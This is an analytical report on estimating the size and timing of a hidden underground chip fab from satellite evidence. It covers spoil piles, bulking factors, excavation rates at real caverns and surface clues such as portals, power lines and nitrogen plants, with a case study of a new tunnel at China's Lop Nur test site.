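*Comprehensive Monitoring of Construction Spoil Disposal Areas in High-Speed Railways* (2025) reports the published test closest to the verifier's problem. It covers the Guangdong section of the Ganzhou-Shenzhen railway, which has 89 tunnels and 69 spoil disposal areas.

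The researchers began by finding the edges of the spoil. They used images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-1, sharpened to a resolution of 2 metres, and had software sort the pixels into 14 groups by colour. Most of one group was spoil, which shows up grey-brown against vegetation, but the group also included a residential area. To remove such mistakes, they checked the results by hand and compared them with a land-use map from 2016, the year before construction began. They also used distance from the railway, because the project's spoil areas all lie within 500 metres of the line. A verifier looking for hidden spoil could also use a land-use map from before construction, but could not assume that the spoil was so close to the construction site.

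They then tested a volume estimate at one area, Yagongshan, over one month in 2018. Satellite radar gave an average surface rise of 4.13 metres, compared with an actual rise of 3.77 metres. They multiplied the radar figure by the outlined area of 16,600 square metres to get 68,600 cubic metres of new spoil. The construction records showed 59,400 cubic metres, so the estimate was 15.5 percent too high.

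Two errors combined to produce this result. The height was 9.5 percent too large. Dividing the recorded volume by the true rise gives an area of about 15,800 square metres, so the outlined area was also about 5 percent too large. If one of the errors had been an underestimate, they would have partly cancelled and the method would have seemed more accurate than it was.

One pile in one month is weak evidence, and the result may be hard to repeat. The researchers used a form of InSAR, which works best for movements of centimetres. Several metres of fresh rock would normally change the surface so much that the radar echoes from the two dates no longer match. Elevation models are probably a safer way to measure a growing pile.

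For a pile that is easy to see, an error of about 15 percent is still a reasonable working assumption. Uncertainty in the bulking factor has a similar effect, since using 1.75 instead of 1.5 lowers the estimated cavern volume by 14 percent.

### Working backwards from a pile in Pyongyang

Skipping a step causes much larger errors. AccessDPRK's *Tunnels to Nowhere* (2022), a blog post by Jacob Bogle, who maps North Korean sites, describes a tunnel in the Sunan district of Pyongyang with a spoil pile that runs beside the road for about 140 metres. Bogle took the pile to be 10 metres wide, assumed it was 3 metres high, and multiplied the three dimensions to get 4,200 cubic metres. He matched this to a tunnel 95 metres long, 11 metres wide and 4 metres high, which has almost the same volume.

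But the 4,200 cubic metres are loose rock, which takes up more space than it did in the ground. With a bulking factor of 1.5, the pile came from 2,800 cubic metres of solid rock. Dividing by the tunnel's cross-section of 44 square metres gives a length of about 64 metres, a third shorter than the original estimate.

The shape matters just as much. Multiplying length, width and height gives the volume of a box with vertical sides, but loose rock cannot stand like that. A ridge 10 metres wide and 3 metres high has sides at 31 degrees, which is plausible for loose material, but it holds only half as much as the box. The width also varies from 10 to 16 metres, according to AccessDPRK. A ridge 16 metres wide with the same slope would be 4.8 metres high.

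| Assumed pile | Bulking factor | Loose volume | In-place volume | Tunnel length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, 10 m wide and 3 m high | none | 4,200 m³ | 4,200 m³ | 95 m |
| Box, 10 m wide and 3 m high | 1.5 | 4,200 m³ | 2,800 m³ | 64 m |
| Box, 10 m wide and 3 m high | 1.75 | 4,200 m³ | 2,400 m³ | 55 m |
| Ridge, 10 m wide and 3 m high | 1.5 | 2,100 m³ | 1,400 m³ | 32 m |
| Ridge, 16 m wide and 4.8 m high | 1.5 | 5,400 m³ | 3,600 m³ | about 80 m |

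The same pile could therefore have come from a tunnel 30 to 80 metres long. Bogle states his assumption about height, and a rough figure is enough for his purpose, but it would not justify an inspection.

Specialists have left out the bulking factor too. In a 2014 article, 38 North estimated a pile at the nuclear test site at 2,000 cubic metres and equated it with 500 metres of tunnel 2 metres wide and 2 metres high. With a bulking factor of 1.5, the tunnel would be about 330 metres long. 38 North then counted a doubling of the pile's area as another 500 metres of digging. That is right if the pile only grew longer, but if it grew in every direction with the same slope, doubling the area would multiply the volume by 2.8.

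Omitting the bulking factor would lead an analyst to overestimate the size of a suspected fab's cleanroom. A spoil pile of 210,000 m³ comes from a cavern of 140,000 m³, which under the middle assumptions has room for a cleanroom of about 4,700 m². Without the bulking factor, the analyst would report 7,000 m².

### Buried slopes and mixed piles

Crews who dig into a mountainside often tip the rock down the slope below the portal. 38 North's *New Tunneling Activity at the North Korean Nuclear Test Site* (2013) describes spoil that slid at least 25 metres down a steep hill from the end of a cart track. The underside of such a pile follows the old hillside, which is now buried.

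An elevation model from before the digging solves this problem. Without one, the analyst has to guess the buried surface from the ground on either side. The spoil in the 69 Chinese railway areas is about 8.6 metres deep on average. At that depth, a 2-metre error in the guessed surface makes the volume wrong by 23 percent, which is more than the error in the Yagongshan test.

A pile can also contain rock from surface work, because builders cut back the hillside to make room for a portal, level the ground for workshops and widen roads. At North Korea's Sohae launch site, workers were cutting into a large hillside near a tunnel entrance while others added soil to a railway bed nearby, according to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025). An analyst who attributed all the loose material at such a site to the tunnel would overestimate the tunnel's size. Comparing elevation models also helps here, because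 a surface cutting appears as a loss of height and a tunnel does not. The analyst can then subtract the volume of the cutting from the total.

### Where the rock can go

The simplest way to dispose of spoil is to pile it or fill a valley with it near the portal. The railway's 69 spoil areas hold 13.68 million cubic metres on 1.58 square kilometres, or about 198,000 cubic metres each. The pilot line's 210,000 cubic metres would slightly exceed one average area, and a Fab 18 phase would fill about 13. Spoil areas leave a bare patch that can stay visible for years, often with drains and slope protection around it. Pabian describes how analysts date a site from the last image in which it is absent. Even coarse images were enough to date the start of construction of a secret Syrian reactor to about late July 2001.

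Spoil also makes good roads and building platforms. At Punggye-ri, crews spread it over the access roads, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2022). The greyish rock was visible on the road surface, and a dump truck near the tunnel carried a load of the same colour. 38 North thought the spoil was probably meant to make the roads more durable, but expected that using spoil this way would make later estimates of tunnel length less precise. At Hagap, another North Korean underground site, spoil went into the foundation of an access road, according to AccessDPRK.

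Resurfacing roads uses little rock. A layer 30 centimetres thick on a road 6 metres wide takes 1,800 cubic metres per kilometre, so the pilot line's spoil would cover about 100 kilometres. A platform can hold far more. The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps' *Earthmoving Operations* (2025) lists compacted volume alongside in-place and loose volume. If compacted rock takes up 1.3 times its original volume, the pilot line would yield about 180,000 cubic metres of fill, enough for a platform 190 metres square and 5 metres thick. An elevation model would show the platform clearly, but an analyst who divided its volume by 1.5 instead of 1.3 would underestimate the cavern by 13 percent. Ordinary builders also use spoil as fill, and Intel's contractors reuse excavated material on a fab site.

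Builders can crush suitable rock into aggregate, the gravel and sand in concrete. Switzerland's Gotthard Base Tunnel produced about 28 million tonnes of spoil, and the builders turned roughly a third of it into aggregate. A fab cavern would probably use a smaller share. The pilot line needs about 5,500 cubic metres of concrete for a lining half a metre thick and another 9,200 for four floors averaging the same thickness. At 1.85 tonnes of aggregate per cubic metre, this concrete uses only about 7 percent of the rock. The signs of this reuse are a crusher, heaps of gravel sorted by size and a concrete plant, all of which are common at large construction sites.

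The railway figures suggest that much of the spoil can be reused. The railway's tunnels total 126.5 kilometres and account for 8.5 million cubic metres of the spoil in the disposal areas, or 67 cubic metres per metre of tunnel. A double-track tunnel for high-speed trains usually has an open cross-section of about 100 square metres. At least a third of the rock therefore seems never to have reached the disposal areas, and it was most likely used in embankments and concrete.

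Very large volumes of spoil can be dumped in water. Builders of the Channel Tunnel put about 4.9 million cubic metres of chalk behind a sea wall near Dover, creating some 30 hectares of new land that is now the Samphire Hoe nature reserve. New land is easy to see, but rock on the bed of a deep lake doesn't appear in an ordinary elevation model, so an analyst would have to rely on signs at the surface, such as barges, loading ramps and muddy water. Rivers can also carry spoil away by accident. In July 2013 a flood removed most of one pile at Punggye-ri, according to the 2017 article from 38 North.

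Old mines and quarries can hold large amounts of spoil. In Sydney, the builders of the NorthConnex road tunnel put about a million cubic metres into the disused Hornsby Quarry, which is enough space for the loose rock from a Dresden-sized fab. Quarries normally get deeper over the years, so one that gets shallower deserves attention, and elevation models can measure the change. The signal is much weaker in a working quarry, because the rock being removed offsets the spoil being added, but loaded trucks driving in would be unusual there.

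The last possibility is a dump far from the portal. London's Crossrail project sent more than 3 million tonnes of excavated material by train and ship to Wallasea Island, on the Essex coast. Distance doesn't really limit the volume, but every load has to be hauled, so the main evidence becomes the traffic rather than the pile. Moving a million cubic metres would take dozens of trucks or a railway siding. The pilot line would need only four trucks, and the analyst would have to connect that light traffic with a pile that might be in another valley.

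### Why a missing pile gives only a lower bound

The volume of an underground space follows from a simple balance:

underground volume = (spoil found ÷ bulking factor) − surface cuttings + rock not found

All three terms on the right are in-place volumes. The analyst can measure the spoil and the cuttings, at least roughly. The volume of rock not found could be anything from zero upwards, so leaving it out gives a minimum size for the dig but no maximum.

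Suppose an analyst finds a pile of 150,000 cubic metres and no surface cuttings. Allowing for a 15 percent overestimate and using a bulking factor of 1.75, the analyst calculates that the dig is at least about 75,000 cubic metres, roughly half of what the pilot line needs. The mountain could still contain a pilot line, because the other 65,000 cubic metres could have been trucked elsewhere. Once broken, that rock would come to about 98,000 cubic metres, or 6,500 truckloads, which is six a day for three years.

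If there is no spoil pile, the lower bound on the excavated volume is zero. AccessDPRK notes that many North Korean underground facilities have no pile because crews carried the debris away. The lack of a pile beside a portal is therefore weak evidence that the tunnel is short.

Failing to find spoil is stronger evidence against a large excavation if the analyst has also checked the other places the rock could have gone. In a remote valley with one road, a million cubic metres of rock would be hard to hide if good elevation models from before and after show no new platform, fill or quarry change. The spoil from a pilot line could still have been trucked out unnoticed if no image captured the trucks. To put an upper limit on the size of the excavation, the analyst needs to know how fast a crew could have removed the rock and how much time they had.

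## How long the digging takes

Each round of drill and blast moves a tunnel forward by only a few metres. *Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern for the Hyper-Kamiokande* (Asaoka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) reports 3 to 4 metres a round in the access tunnels for a neutrino detector under a Japanese mountain. After each blast, the crew hauled away the broken rock, knocked down loose pieces, sprayed the surface with concrete and bolted it before drilling again.

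A crew that completes one round a day extends a tunnel by about 100 metres a month. At that rate, the one-kilometre access tunnel in the fab estimate would take ten months. Digging it would produce only 3,600 cubic metres of rock a month, because the face is 6 metres wide and 6 metres high.

### From the roof down

Crews excavate a cavern from the top down. At DUNE, a neutrino experiment almost a mile under South Dakota, miners first drove a small pilot tunnel to check the rock and groundwater, according to Fermilab's *Excavation of massive underground caverns for DUNE halfway complete*. They then widened the tunnel to the cavern's full span, secured the roof and blasted downward.

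Crews dig a cavern downward in horizontal slices called benches. At Hyper-Kamiokande, they dug the cavern's dome in six rings and the cylinder below it in 19 benches, each 3 to 4 metres high. They dropped the broken rock down a shaft in the middle of the cylinder, and trucks collected it at the bottom.

Working downward lets crews reach the roof and upper walls while standing on rock they have not yet removed. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society's *Norwegian Rock Caverns* (2016) advises installing permanent support as the benches descend, because reaching the upper walls again later is expensive. In September 2024, Hyper-Kamiokande's crews found cracks in the sprayed concrete several benches above the floor and had to stop digging and put up scaffolding to install more anchors. The cavern was finished about six months late, according to the University of Tokyo.

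Benching produces rock much faster than the earlier stages. DUNE's crews started underground in April 2021 and had removed 395,000 tons by January 2023, or about 19,000 tons a month. Fermilab's *LBNF/DUNE gears up for next stage of construction in South Dakota* (2023) puts the total at about 550,000 tons by July 2023, and LBNF/DUNE's *Colossal Caverns* (2024) gives 819,600 tons at completion in February 2024. The monthly average rose to about 26,000 tons and then to more than 38,000. An analyst who extrapolated from a spoil pile's growth in the first year would badly underestimate the size of the final cavern.

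### Why boring machines don't replace blasting

A tunnel boring machine grinds through rock with a rotating cutter head, leaving a round tunnel. One of the largest is digging a railway tunnel under the Yangtze. Shanghai Municipal Government's *World's largest high-speed-rail tunneling machine passes 10,000 meters beneath Yangtze* (2025) gives its length as 148 metres, its weight as about 4,000 tonnes, and the diameter of its cutter head as 15.4 metres.

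In its first 10 kilometres, that machine removed about 1.9 million cubic metres of ground, slightly more than the middle estimate for a Fab 18 phase. But the tunnel is the wrong shape for a fab. The largest square that fits inside its 15.4-metre-wide circular cross-section has sides of 10.9 metres, and even the compact fab design is 15 metres tall.

A smaller machine could bore the access tunnel, but one kilometre of tunnel hardly justifies assembling it. On Norway's Follo Line railway, builders dug a cavern just to put a boring machine together. A fab builder would probably use drill and blast for most of the work.

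### Rates at five real sites

Multiconsult's *Gjøvik Olympic Hall*, a page from the ice hockey hall's engineers, says crews removed 140,000 cubic metres and supported the rock in only nine months. That is almost exactly the middle estimate for the pilot line.

Digging Hyper-Kamiokande's 321,000-cubic-metre main cavern took from November 2022 to July 2025. Its access tunnels and smaller caverns bring the total to 479,000 cubic metres, and work on those began in May 2021. Excavation averaged about 9,400 cubic metres a month over the whole period, close to the rate for the main cavern alone.

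DUNE's crews removed 309,700 cubic yards of rock, or about 237,000 cubic metres. This must be the rock's volume before excavation, because the reported weight implies 3.1 tonnes per cubic metre, far too dense for loose rock. The average over 34 months is only 7,000 cubic metres a month, partly because everything had to pass through an old mine shaft, including machines that workers took apart to get them down. UChicago News' *The colossal caverns for Fermilab’s DUNE experiment have been fully excavated* says that blasting and removing rock took almost two years of the project, which would make the rate during that time about 10,000 cubic metres a month.

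Digging out Cheyenne Mountain, the US military command centre in Colorado, took 367 days, according to Chavana's *Airmen operate America's fortress*. Published figures for the amount of rock removed differ. NORAD's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* (2013) gives 693,000 tons of granite, which is about 230,000 cubic metres in place at AusIMM's density. Chavana gives more than 460,000 cubic yards of debris, or about 350,000 cubic metres. These two figures are consistent if Chavana's is the volume of loose rock, which would mean a bulking factor of about 1.5. CSPM's *NORAD*, a history by a US Space Force historian, gives a lower figure of more than 6 million cubic feet, or 170,000 cubic metres.

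At the Baihetan hydropower station in China, the powerhouse cavern on the left bank is 438 metres long, 34 metres wide and 88.7 metres high. Crews dug it in ten layers over more than four years, from 2014 to 2018, according to *A case study on the stability of a big underground powerhouse cavern*. Multiplying the dimensions gives 1.3 million cubic metres, which is somewhat too high because the cavern isn't a perfect box.

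| Site | In-place volume | Digging time | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gjøvik hall | 140,000 m³ | 9 months | 15,600 m³ |
| Hyper-Kamiokande, main cavern | 321,000 m³ | 33 months | 9,700 m³ |
| DUNE, caverns and tunnels | 237,000 m³ | 34 months | 7,000 m³ |
| Cheyenne Mountain | 230,000 m³ | 12 months | 19,000 m³ |
| Baihetan, left powerhouse | up to 1.3 million m³ | about 50 months | up to 26,000 m³ |

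For a single fab hall, 10,000 to 20,000 cubic metres a month seems a fair range. Gjøvik, probably the closest match, falls in the middle. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society notes that excavation slows as caverns get taller, and Gjøvik is 25 metres high, about the same as a fab hall with an arched roof. Its roof was harder to dig, though, with a span of 61 metres. *Excavation of the Gjovik Olympic Mountain Hall* (1995) gives the usual span of a rock cavern as 15 to 25 metres.

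### More working faces

A builder can shorten the schedule by digging in several places at once. Two crews digging a one-kilometre tunnel from opposite ends finish in five months, while one crew would take ten. DUNE's plan was to dig its three caverns at the same time, according to Construction Equipment Guide.

The Baihetan hydropower station shows how fast a state can dig. Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Key technical innovations in the construction of Baihetan Hydropower Station Project*, count more than 400 tunnels and shafts with a total volume of about 25 million cubic metres. Preparation began in October 2010 and the last turbines started up in December 2022, according to Zhang's *金沙江白鹤滩水电站工程*, a paper from the company that designed the station. Even if the digging had taken all twelve years, it would have averaged about 170,000 cubic metres a month. A country with that kind of industry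 has no obvious limit on how fast it could excavate a fab.

Faster digging is easier to see. Each additional 10,000 cubic metres a month means about 1,000 more truckloads, or 33 a day. Every extra portal needs a road, a level work area and somewhere to put the rock. DUNE's contractor had 145 people on site at the halfway point. If that workforce dug at DUNE's peak rate, a site removing 80,000 cubic metres a month would need about a thousand people at the same output per person, and they would need nearby housing or a lot of buses.

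### Schedules for the three fabs

The table uses the middle volumes from the fab estimate and the same arrangement of 30-metre-wide halls. It allows ten months for a one-kilometre access tunnel and then applies the cavern rates to the remaining rock.

| Case | Halls | Whole site at 10,000 m³ a month | Every hall at 10,000 m³ a month | Every hall at 20,000 m³ a month | Truckloads a day at 10,000 m³ per hall |
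|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot line | 1 | 20 months | 20 months | 15 months | 33 |
| Pilot line with double the cleanroom | 2 | 34 months | 22 months | 16 months | 67 |
| Dresden size | 4 | 72 months | 26 months | 18 months | 133 |
| One Fab 18 phase | 8 | 176 months | 31 months | 20 months | 267 |

Digging the space for a Fab 18 phase would take almost 15 years if the whole site removed rock at Hyper-Kamiokande's pace, which is too slow to be useful to most governments. If crews dig all eight halls at once, the work takes less than three years, not much longer than for the pilot line. A larger fab then increases traffic more than it lengthens the digging.

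Digging the access tunnel takes at least half of the excavation time for the pilot line. A shorter tunnel would save several months, while faster cavern work would save only five months.

All these schedules assume that the rock causes no serious trouble. Unexpected ground is one of the most common causes of delay in underground projects, according to the Norwegian Tunnelling Society. At Cheyenne Mountain, engineers discovered cracks running parallel to the planned corridors and had to rotate the whole layout by 70 degrees. Builders can reduce this risk by exploring the rock first, but that also takes time. Before work began at Baihetan, crews dug 440 exploratory adits totalling 55 kilometres.

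### From digging time to a maximum size

Digging time can be used to estimate the maximum size of an underground space, while the spoil gives a minimum. Suppose an image shows an untouched hillside, and another taken 18 months later shows a finished tunnel with a single portal. If the access tunnel took ten months, eight were left for the cavern. Digging one hall at 20,000 cubic metres a month would remove 160,000 cubic metres in that time, and the tunnel adds 36,000. The total of about 200,000 cubic metres is enough for a pilot line but not for a Dresden-sized fab.

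The weak point is the assumption of one hall, because a tunnel can branch underground and satellites can't see how many crews are working behind the portal. A safer limit comes from the number of trucks the tunnel could handle. If a loaded truck left every five minutes, day and night, trucks could remove about 86,000 cubic metres of in-place rock a month. That would be 690,000 in eight months, enough for the Dresden-sized fab after all. To rule that out, the analyst would need images from those eight months that show much lighter traffic.

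### Lining, drainage and tools

Turning an empty cavern into a working fab also takes a long time. For comparison, TSMC broke ground on the first phase of Fab 18 in January 2018 and planned to start moving in equipment in the first quarter of 2019 and reach volume production in early 2020. That schedule allowed about a year for the building and another for installing the tools and getting the process to work.

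The excavated hall provides the outer shell, but builders still have to add floors, walls, pipes and drains. Water can be a problem. At Cheyenne Mountain, snowmelt and spring rain flooded the main access tunnel, and crews brought in some of the electronics by rowboat. Hyper-Kamiokande's site was nearly dry, probably because old mine tunnels had already drained the rock.

Other underground projects suggest that two years is optimistic:

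- Gjøvik took two years in total, so about 15 months were left after the rock work, and that was for an ice rink.
- DUNE's buildings and infrastructure were scheduled for 2024 to 2026, after the excavation, according to SAME (2023), a society of American military engineers.
- Baihetan's first turbines started up in June 2021, about three years after crews finished digging the left powerhouse.
- Cheyenne Mountain's buildings took from March 1963 to January 1965, and its electronics from May 1965 to April 1966. That is 33 months of work, even without the gaps between stages.

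If crews dug 10,000 cubic metres a month in every hall and fitting-out then took two years, the pilot line would take 44 months, the Dresden-sized fab 50 and the Fab 18 phase 55. If fitting-out took 33 months, as at Cheyenne Mountain, each would take nine months longer. Crews could save some time by building in one hall while digging the next, but they would probably have to finish nearby blasting before installing vibration-sensitive tools.

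So a verifier who spotted the dig in its first six months would have at least about three years to investigate before the fab made chips in volume. These totals also assume that the state already has the tools and knows how to run the process.

### How many chances to see it

The number of usable images taken during the digging is roughly:

usable images = days of digging ÷ days between images × share with a clear view

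The table assumes that every hall advances at 10,000 cubic metres a month and that cloud or darkness spoils half of the images.

| Case | Days of digging | One image a day | One every 5 days | One every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot line | 600 | 300 | 60 | 10 |
| Dresden size | 780 | 390 | 78 | 13 |
| One Fab 18 phase | 930 | 465 | 93 | 15 |

Even one image a month gives about ten clear views of the pilot line's excavation. Portals, roads and spoil piles stay in place, so one good image can be enough to record them. Trucks are harder to catch because an image shows only those on the road when it is taken.

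The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, but each pixel covers a 10-metre square, which is larger than a truck or a 6-metre portal. The pilot line's 210,000 cubic metres of spoil, piled as deep as the average Chinese railway spoil area, would cover about 24,000 square metres, or 240 pixels. An analyst would see a new bare patch but need a sharper image to find the tunnel.

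### Why many images may not help

Suppose each clear image gives the verifier a 5 percent chance of noticing that something is wrong. Sixty images would raise the total to 95 percent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) if those chances were independent, but they aren't. If nobody is looking at the valley, the chance is zero no matter how many images are taken. If an analyst looks at the site early on and decides it is a quarry, later images will probably look like the same quarry getting bigger.

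Software could monitor the neglected valleys by comparing new images with old ones and flagging fresh bare ground. It would also flag mines, landslides and new roads, so someone would have to check the results.

Many of the real tunnels on that list would be about the right size for a small fab. The Ulriken water treatment plant in Bergen, Norway, required 120,000 cubic metres of excavation, slightly less than the pilot line. Asaoka and colleagues list gas storage caverns in Japan of 281,000 to 317,000 cubic metres, about what the pilot line would need with twice the cleanroom. A remote location isn't conclusive either. Water Power Magazine's *Lianghekou pumped storage project marks major construction milestones* reports that in February 2026 crews finished excavating an underground powerhouse at Lianghekou, about 3,000 metres up on the plateau of western Sichuan.

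The images are more useful once other evidence, such as an unusual equipment order or a worker's tip, points to a particular valley. An analyst can then check the archive to see when the portal appeared and how fast the pile grew. But if the tip comes in the third year of a four-year project, the verifier may have only a year left to get inspectors to the site.

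## Reading portals, support works and ground movement

An analyst can use surface works to judge how far an underground project has progressed, but they are a much weaker guide to its purpose, because nearly every underground project needs roads, explosives, concrete, air and power in roughly the same order.

A clue is strong if a fab would usually produce it and other projects usually would not. A weak clue rules out only some of the alternatives, and a shared clue is consistent with almost any underground project.

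### From survey tracks to the portal

The first signs are new tracks and small cleared pads where crews drill into the rock to test it. *Detecting shallow subsurface anomalies with airborne and spaceborne remote sensing* (Morley, Mather and colleagues, 2024), a review of 113 papers, lists new tracks, spoil heaps, construction vehicles and generators as usually clear evidence of underground work. The spread of the drill pads hints at how much of the mountain the builder is considering, but builders also survey sites they then abandon.

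Next, crews cut the slope back to a steep face and level a work area in front of it. The portal's width is a poor guide to the facility's purpose, because any portal has to be wide enough for the digging equipment. In *Deeply Buried Facilities*, a US Air War College paper, Sepp (2000) considers 16 feet (4.9 metres) a reasonable diameter for an access tunnel, since nearly all construction equipment fits under a 15-foot bridge. Crated chipmaking tools need less room than that, so a fab's portal would probably be only as wide as the digging equipment required. A much wider portal suggests that large vehicles will drive in and out, which is weak evidence against a fab.

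The portal's height above sea level helps in estimating how deep a hall is. If the portal is at 1,200 metres, the ridge is at 1,700 metres and the tunnel runs level, a hall under the ridge has nearly 500 metres of overburden. If the tunnel instead descends at 10 percent for a kilometre, that adds another 100 metres.

The analyst doesn't know where the hall is, though. Sepp calculates that a tunnel 8,000 feet (2.4 kilometres) long could end anywhere within about 4,600 acres (19 square kilometres) around its entrance, or within a half-circle of half that area if it doesn't double back. For the one-kilometre tunnel in the fab estimate, the half-circle covers 1.6 square kilometres. Even the eight halls of a Fab 18 phase would lie under only about 7 percent of that area.

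Great depth may be slight evidence that a site is not a fab. Sepp cites a study by the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, which recommended chambers no more than 40 feet wide and 45 feet high (12 by 14 metres) under 2,000 feet of rock, for the best chance of surviving an attack. A chamber of that height is too low even for the compact fab design. Larger halls can stand at that depth, as the 69-metre-wide Hyper-Kamiokande cavern does about 600 metres down, but its builders did not have to design it to withstand bombing.

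### Explosives, workers and spoil

Explosives stores are small buildings set apart from everything else, often behind earth banks and a fence. They suggest that crews are blasting, but quarries and road builders also blast.

Workers' housing gives a rough idea of the size of the workforce. At DUNE's output per worker, a pilot line would need about 130 people and a Fab 18 phase about a thousand. Housing for a thousand people in an empty valley is a sign of a large project. If there is a town nearby, the workers may live there, in which case housing at the site doesn't indicate how many there are.

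Spoil haulage is more informative, because its pace changes when crews reach the cavern. At the earlier digging rates, the pilot line's access tunnel yields about 5,400 loose cubic metres a month and its cavern about 15,000. An analyst who measured the spoil regularly would see the monthly volume nearly triple after about ten months. A road tunnel with a face of 80 square metres would produce about 12,000 loose cubic metres a month from the start, with no such jump.

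The total amount of spoil per portal is less useful. The pilot line's 140,000 cubic metres could come out of a single portal, and a road tunnel 3.5 kilometres long with a cross-section of 80 square metres produces the same amount per portal, 280,000 cubic metres through two. Digging time is a better way to tell them apart. A single 6-by-6-metre tunnel yielding 140,000 cubic metres would be 3.9 kilometres long and take more than three years to dig, so if the rock came out in 20 months, there must be a cavern or several branches inside.

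Concrete plants usually appear early, because crews spray concrete on fresh rock, and they stay for the lining and floors. The pilot line needs about 14,700 cubic metres of concrete by the earlier estimate, roughly a tenth of the rock volume. A road tunnel with a lining 40 centimetres thick needs about 15 percent of its rock volume, so the amount of concrete doesn't distinguish a fab from a road tunnel.

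Drills use water and groundwater seeps in, so muddy water runs out of the portal, often into settling ponds. Fresh mud in the ponds shows that digging is continuing. The amount of water depends more on cracks in the rock than on the size of the hall.

### Air, power and water

Crews need fresh air to clear fumes from blasting and diesel engines, so a ventilation shaft may appear long before anyone installs a machine. The final shafts depend on what the facility will house. A fab, for example, can't recirculate all its air because its tools exhaust acids and solvents.

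There seems to be no published air requirement for an underground fab, so this estimate assumes 60 cubic metres of fresh air an hour for each square metre of cleanroom. At that rate, the pilot line would need 77 cubic metres a second. With air moving at 10 metres a second, that would take one intake shaft and one exhaust shaft, each about 3 metres across. A Fab 18 phase would need nearly 1,000 cubic metres a second, or four intake and four exhaust shafts, each 5.5 metres across. Large mines and long road tunnels also move hundreds of cubic metres a second, so only the largest fab's shafts would be unusual.

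Power is similar. Large commercial fabs commonly draw 100 megawatts or more. If a Fab 18 phase draws 100 megawatts and power scales with cleanroom area, the pilot line would draw about 8 megawatts. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a data centre with 8,000 H100-equivalents would draw the same amount. An ordinary regional line could carry 8 megawatts, but 100 megawatts would require a high-voltage line and a large substation. The date of the connection also matters, because drills and fans need electricity too. A second, bigger line that arrives after the spoil has stopped growing is better evidence of a factory or a data centre than the first line.

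If a Fab 18 phase uses 30,000 cubic metres of water a day, the pilot line's share is 2,400 cubic metres, which fits through a single pipe 20 centimetres wide. Satellite images could show the trench while it was open, but not what the pipe was for.

A fab's waste is more distinctive than its supply. A fab has to treat wastewater containing acids and fluoride and clean its exhaust with scrubbers. Large fabs also use so much nitrogen that they usually have a nearby plant with a tall distillation column to separate it from air. Together, these would be strong evidence, since a missile store, a road tunnel and a data centre need none of them. But they appear late, a pilot line may not need its own nitrogen plant, and some of the equipment could be inside the mountain.

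Hardening and landscaping come last. Hardening means covering the portals with concrete, rock and soil, as crews did at Pickaxe Mountain. It suggests that the builder expects an attack, which makes a road tunnel or an ordinary mine unlikely, though a missile store remains plausible. Replanted slopes mostly show that the heavy digging is over. They are weak evidence of the site's purpose, because builders of ordinary roads and dams replant too.

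### What else it could be

Some of the alternatives are easy to recognise while digging is still under way if the analyst looks beyond the portal. A road or railway tunnel has a second portal on the far side of the mountain, and a route that leads to it. A hydropower station's powerhouse cavern could easily hold a fab, but the station also needs a reservoir and tunnels that carry water. A working mine keeps producing ore, and usually has a processing plant and ponds of fine waste.

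A missile store and a data centre are harder to exclude. A missile store needs little water or power once it is finished, but that difference from a fab shows only near the end of construction. A data centre needs as much power as a fab and must remove as much heat. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite images may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings even above ground. They say cooling equipment may help, but a fab has that too.

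| Clue | What it shows about the dig | Grade as evidence of a fab |
|---|---|---|
| Survey tracks and drill pads | Someone is testing the ground | Shared |
| Portals of ordinary width | Where tunnels start, and a rough depth | Shared |
| Explosives stores | Crews are probably blasting | Shared |
| Workers' housing | Rough size of the workforce | Shared |
| Sudden rise in spoil from one portal | Crews have reached a cavern or opened branches | Weak, counts against a simple tunnel |
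| Concrete plant and muddy drainage | Work is under way | Shared |
| Very large air shafts | Heavy ventilation | Weak, fits mines and road tunnels |
| Large power supply added after digging | A heavy user of electricity | Weak, fits a data centre |
| Chemical wastewater plant, scrubbers and nitrogen plant | An industrial process inside | Strong, but late |
| Hardened portals | The builder expects an attack | Weak, fits a missile store |
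| Replanted slopes | The main digging is over | Shared |

The clues available while crews are still digging are all weak, but several together can narrow the list of possible uses. If a large power line is later built to a cavern in a valley with no reservoir, ore or through road, the cavern is probably for a data centre or a factory. Images are less useful for telling those two apart than other evidence, such as the undeclared purchases of chipmaking machines that Baker suggests looking for.

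### Lop Nur, a new tunnel with no clear purpose

The same difficulty arises at Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site in the Xinjiang desert. NPR's *A New Tunnel Is Spotted At A Chinese Nuclear Test Site* (2021) reported that AllSource Analysis, a private satellite imagery firm, had found a possible new tunnel and new roads there. The firm's Renny Babiarz said the tunnel's purpose was far from clear.

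Shin, Richard and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, examined the place much more closely for the Open Nuclear Network, a Vienna-based research group. They ordered images with a resolution of 0.3 to 0.5 metres for small areas of interest, used coarser ones to watch the surroundings, and went back through the archive. The new area is about 20 kilometres east of an older zone where China tested weapons in vertical shafts. They divide it into four parts:

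- Area 1 had a possible cover over a tunnel entrance, a possible spoil pile, sheds, containers and building materials. Work there began by April 2021.
- Area 2 probably supports the others. Work began by July 2021, and the area grew and stayed busy.
- Area 3 had a tower by December 2021. Sharper images from August 2022 suggest that it was a drilling rig.
- Area 4 had another possible rig in July 2021, which was gone by September. Sheds or large containers then appeared along the road to it in August 2022, followed by vehicles and possible mining carts. A second horizontal dig may have started beside that road.

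Shin and colleagues conclude that China probably wants to keep the ability to resume nuclear testing, but they found no sign that a test was imminent. They also say crews could be drilling to clean up contamination, study the geology, prospect for minerals, prepare deep boreholes for nuclear waste, or build a place for experiments with conventional explosives. Prospecting is plausible because China's largest potassium sulphate plant is about 200 kilometres away.

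Everything at the new area is a shared clue by the grades above. The main reason to suspect nuclear testing is the site's history, and an unknown valley containing a fab would have no such history.

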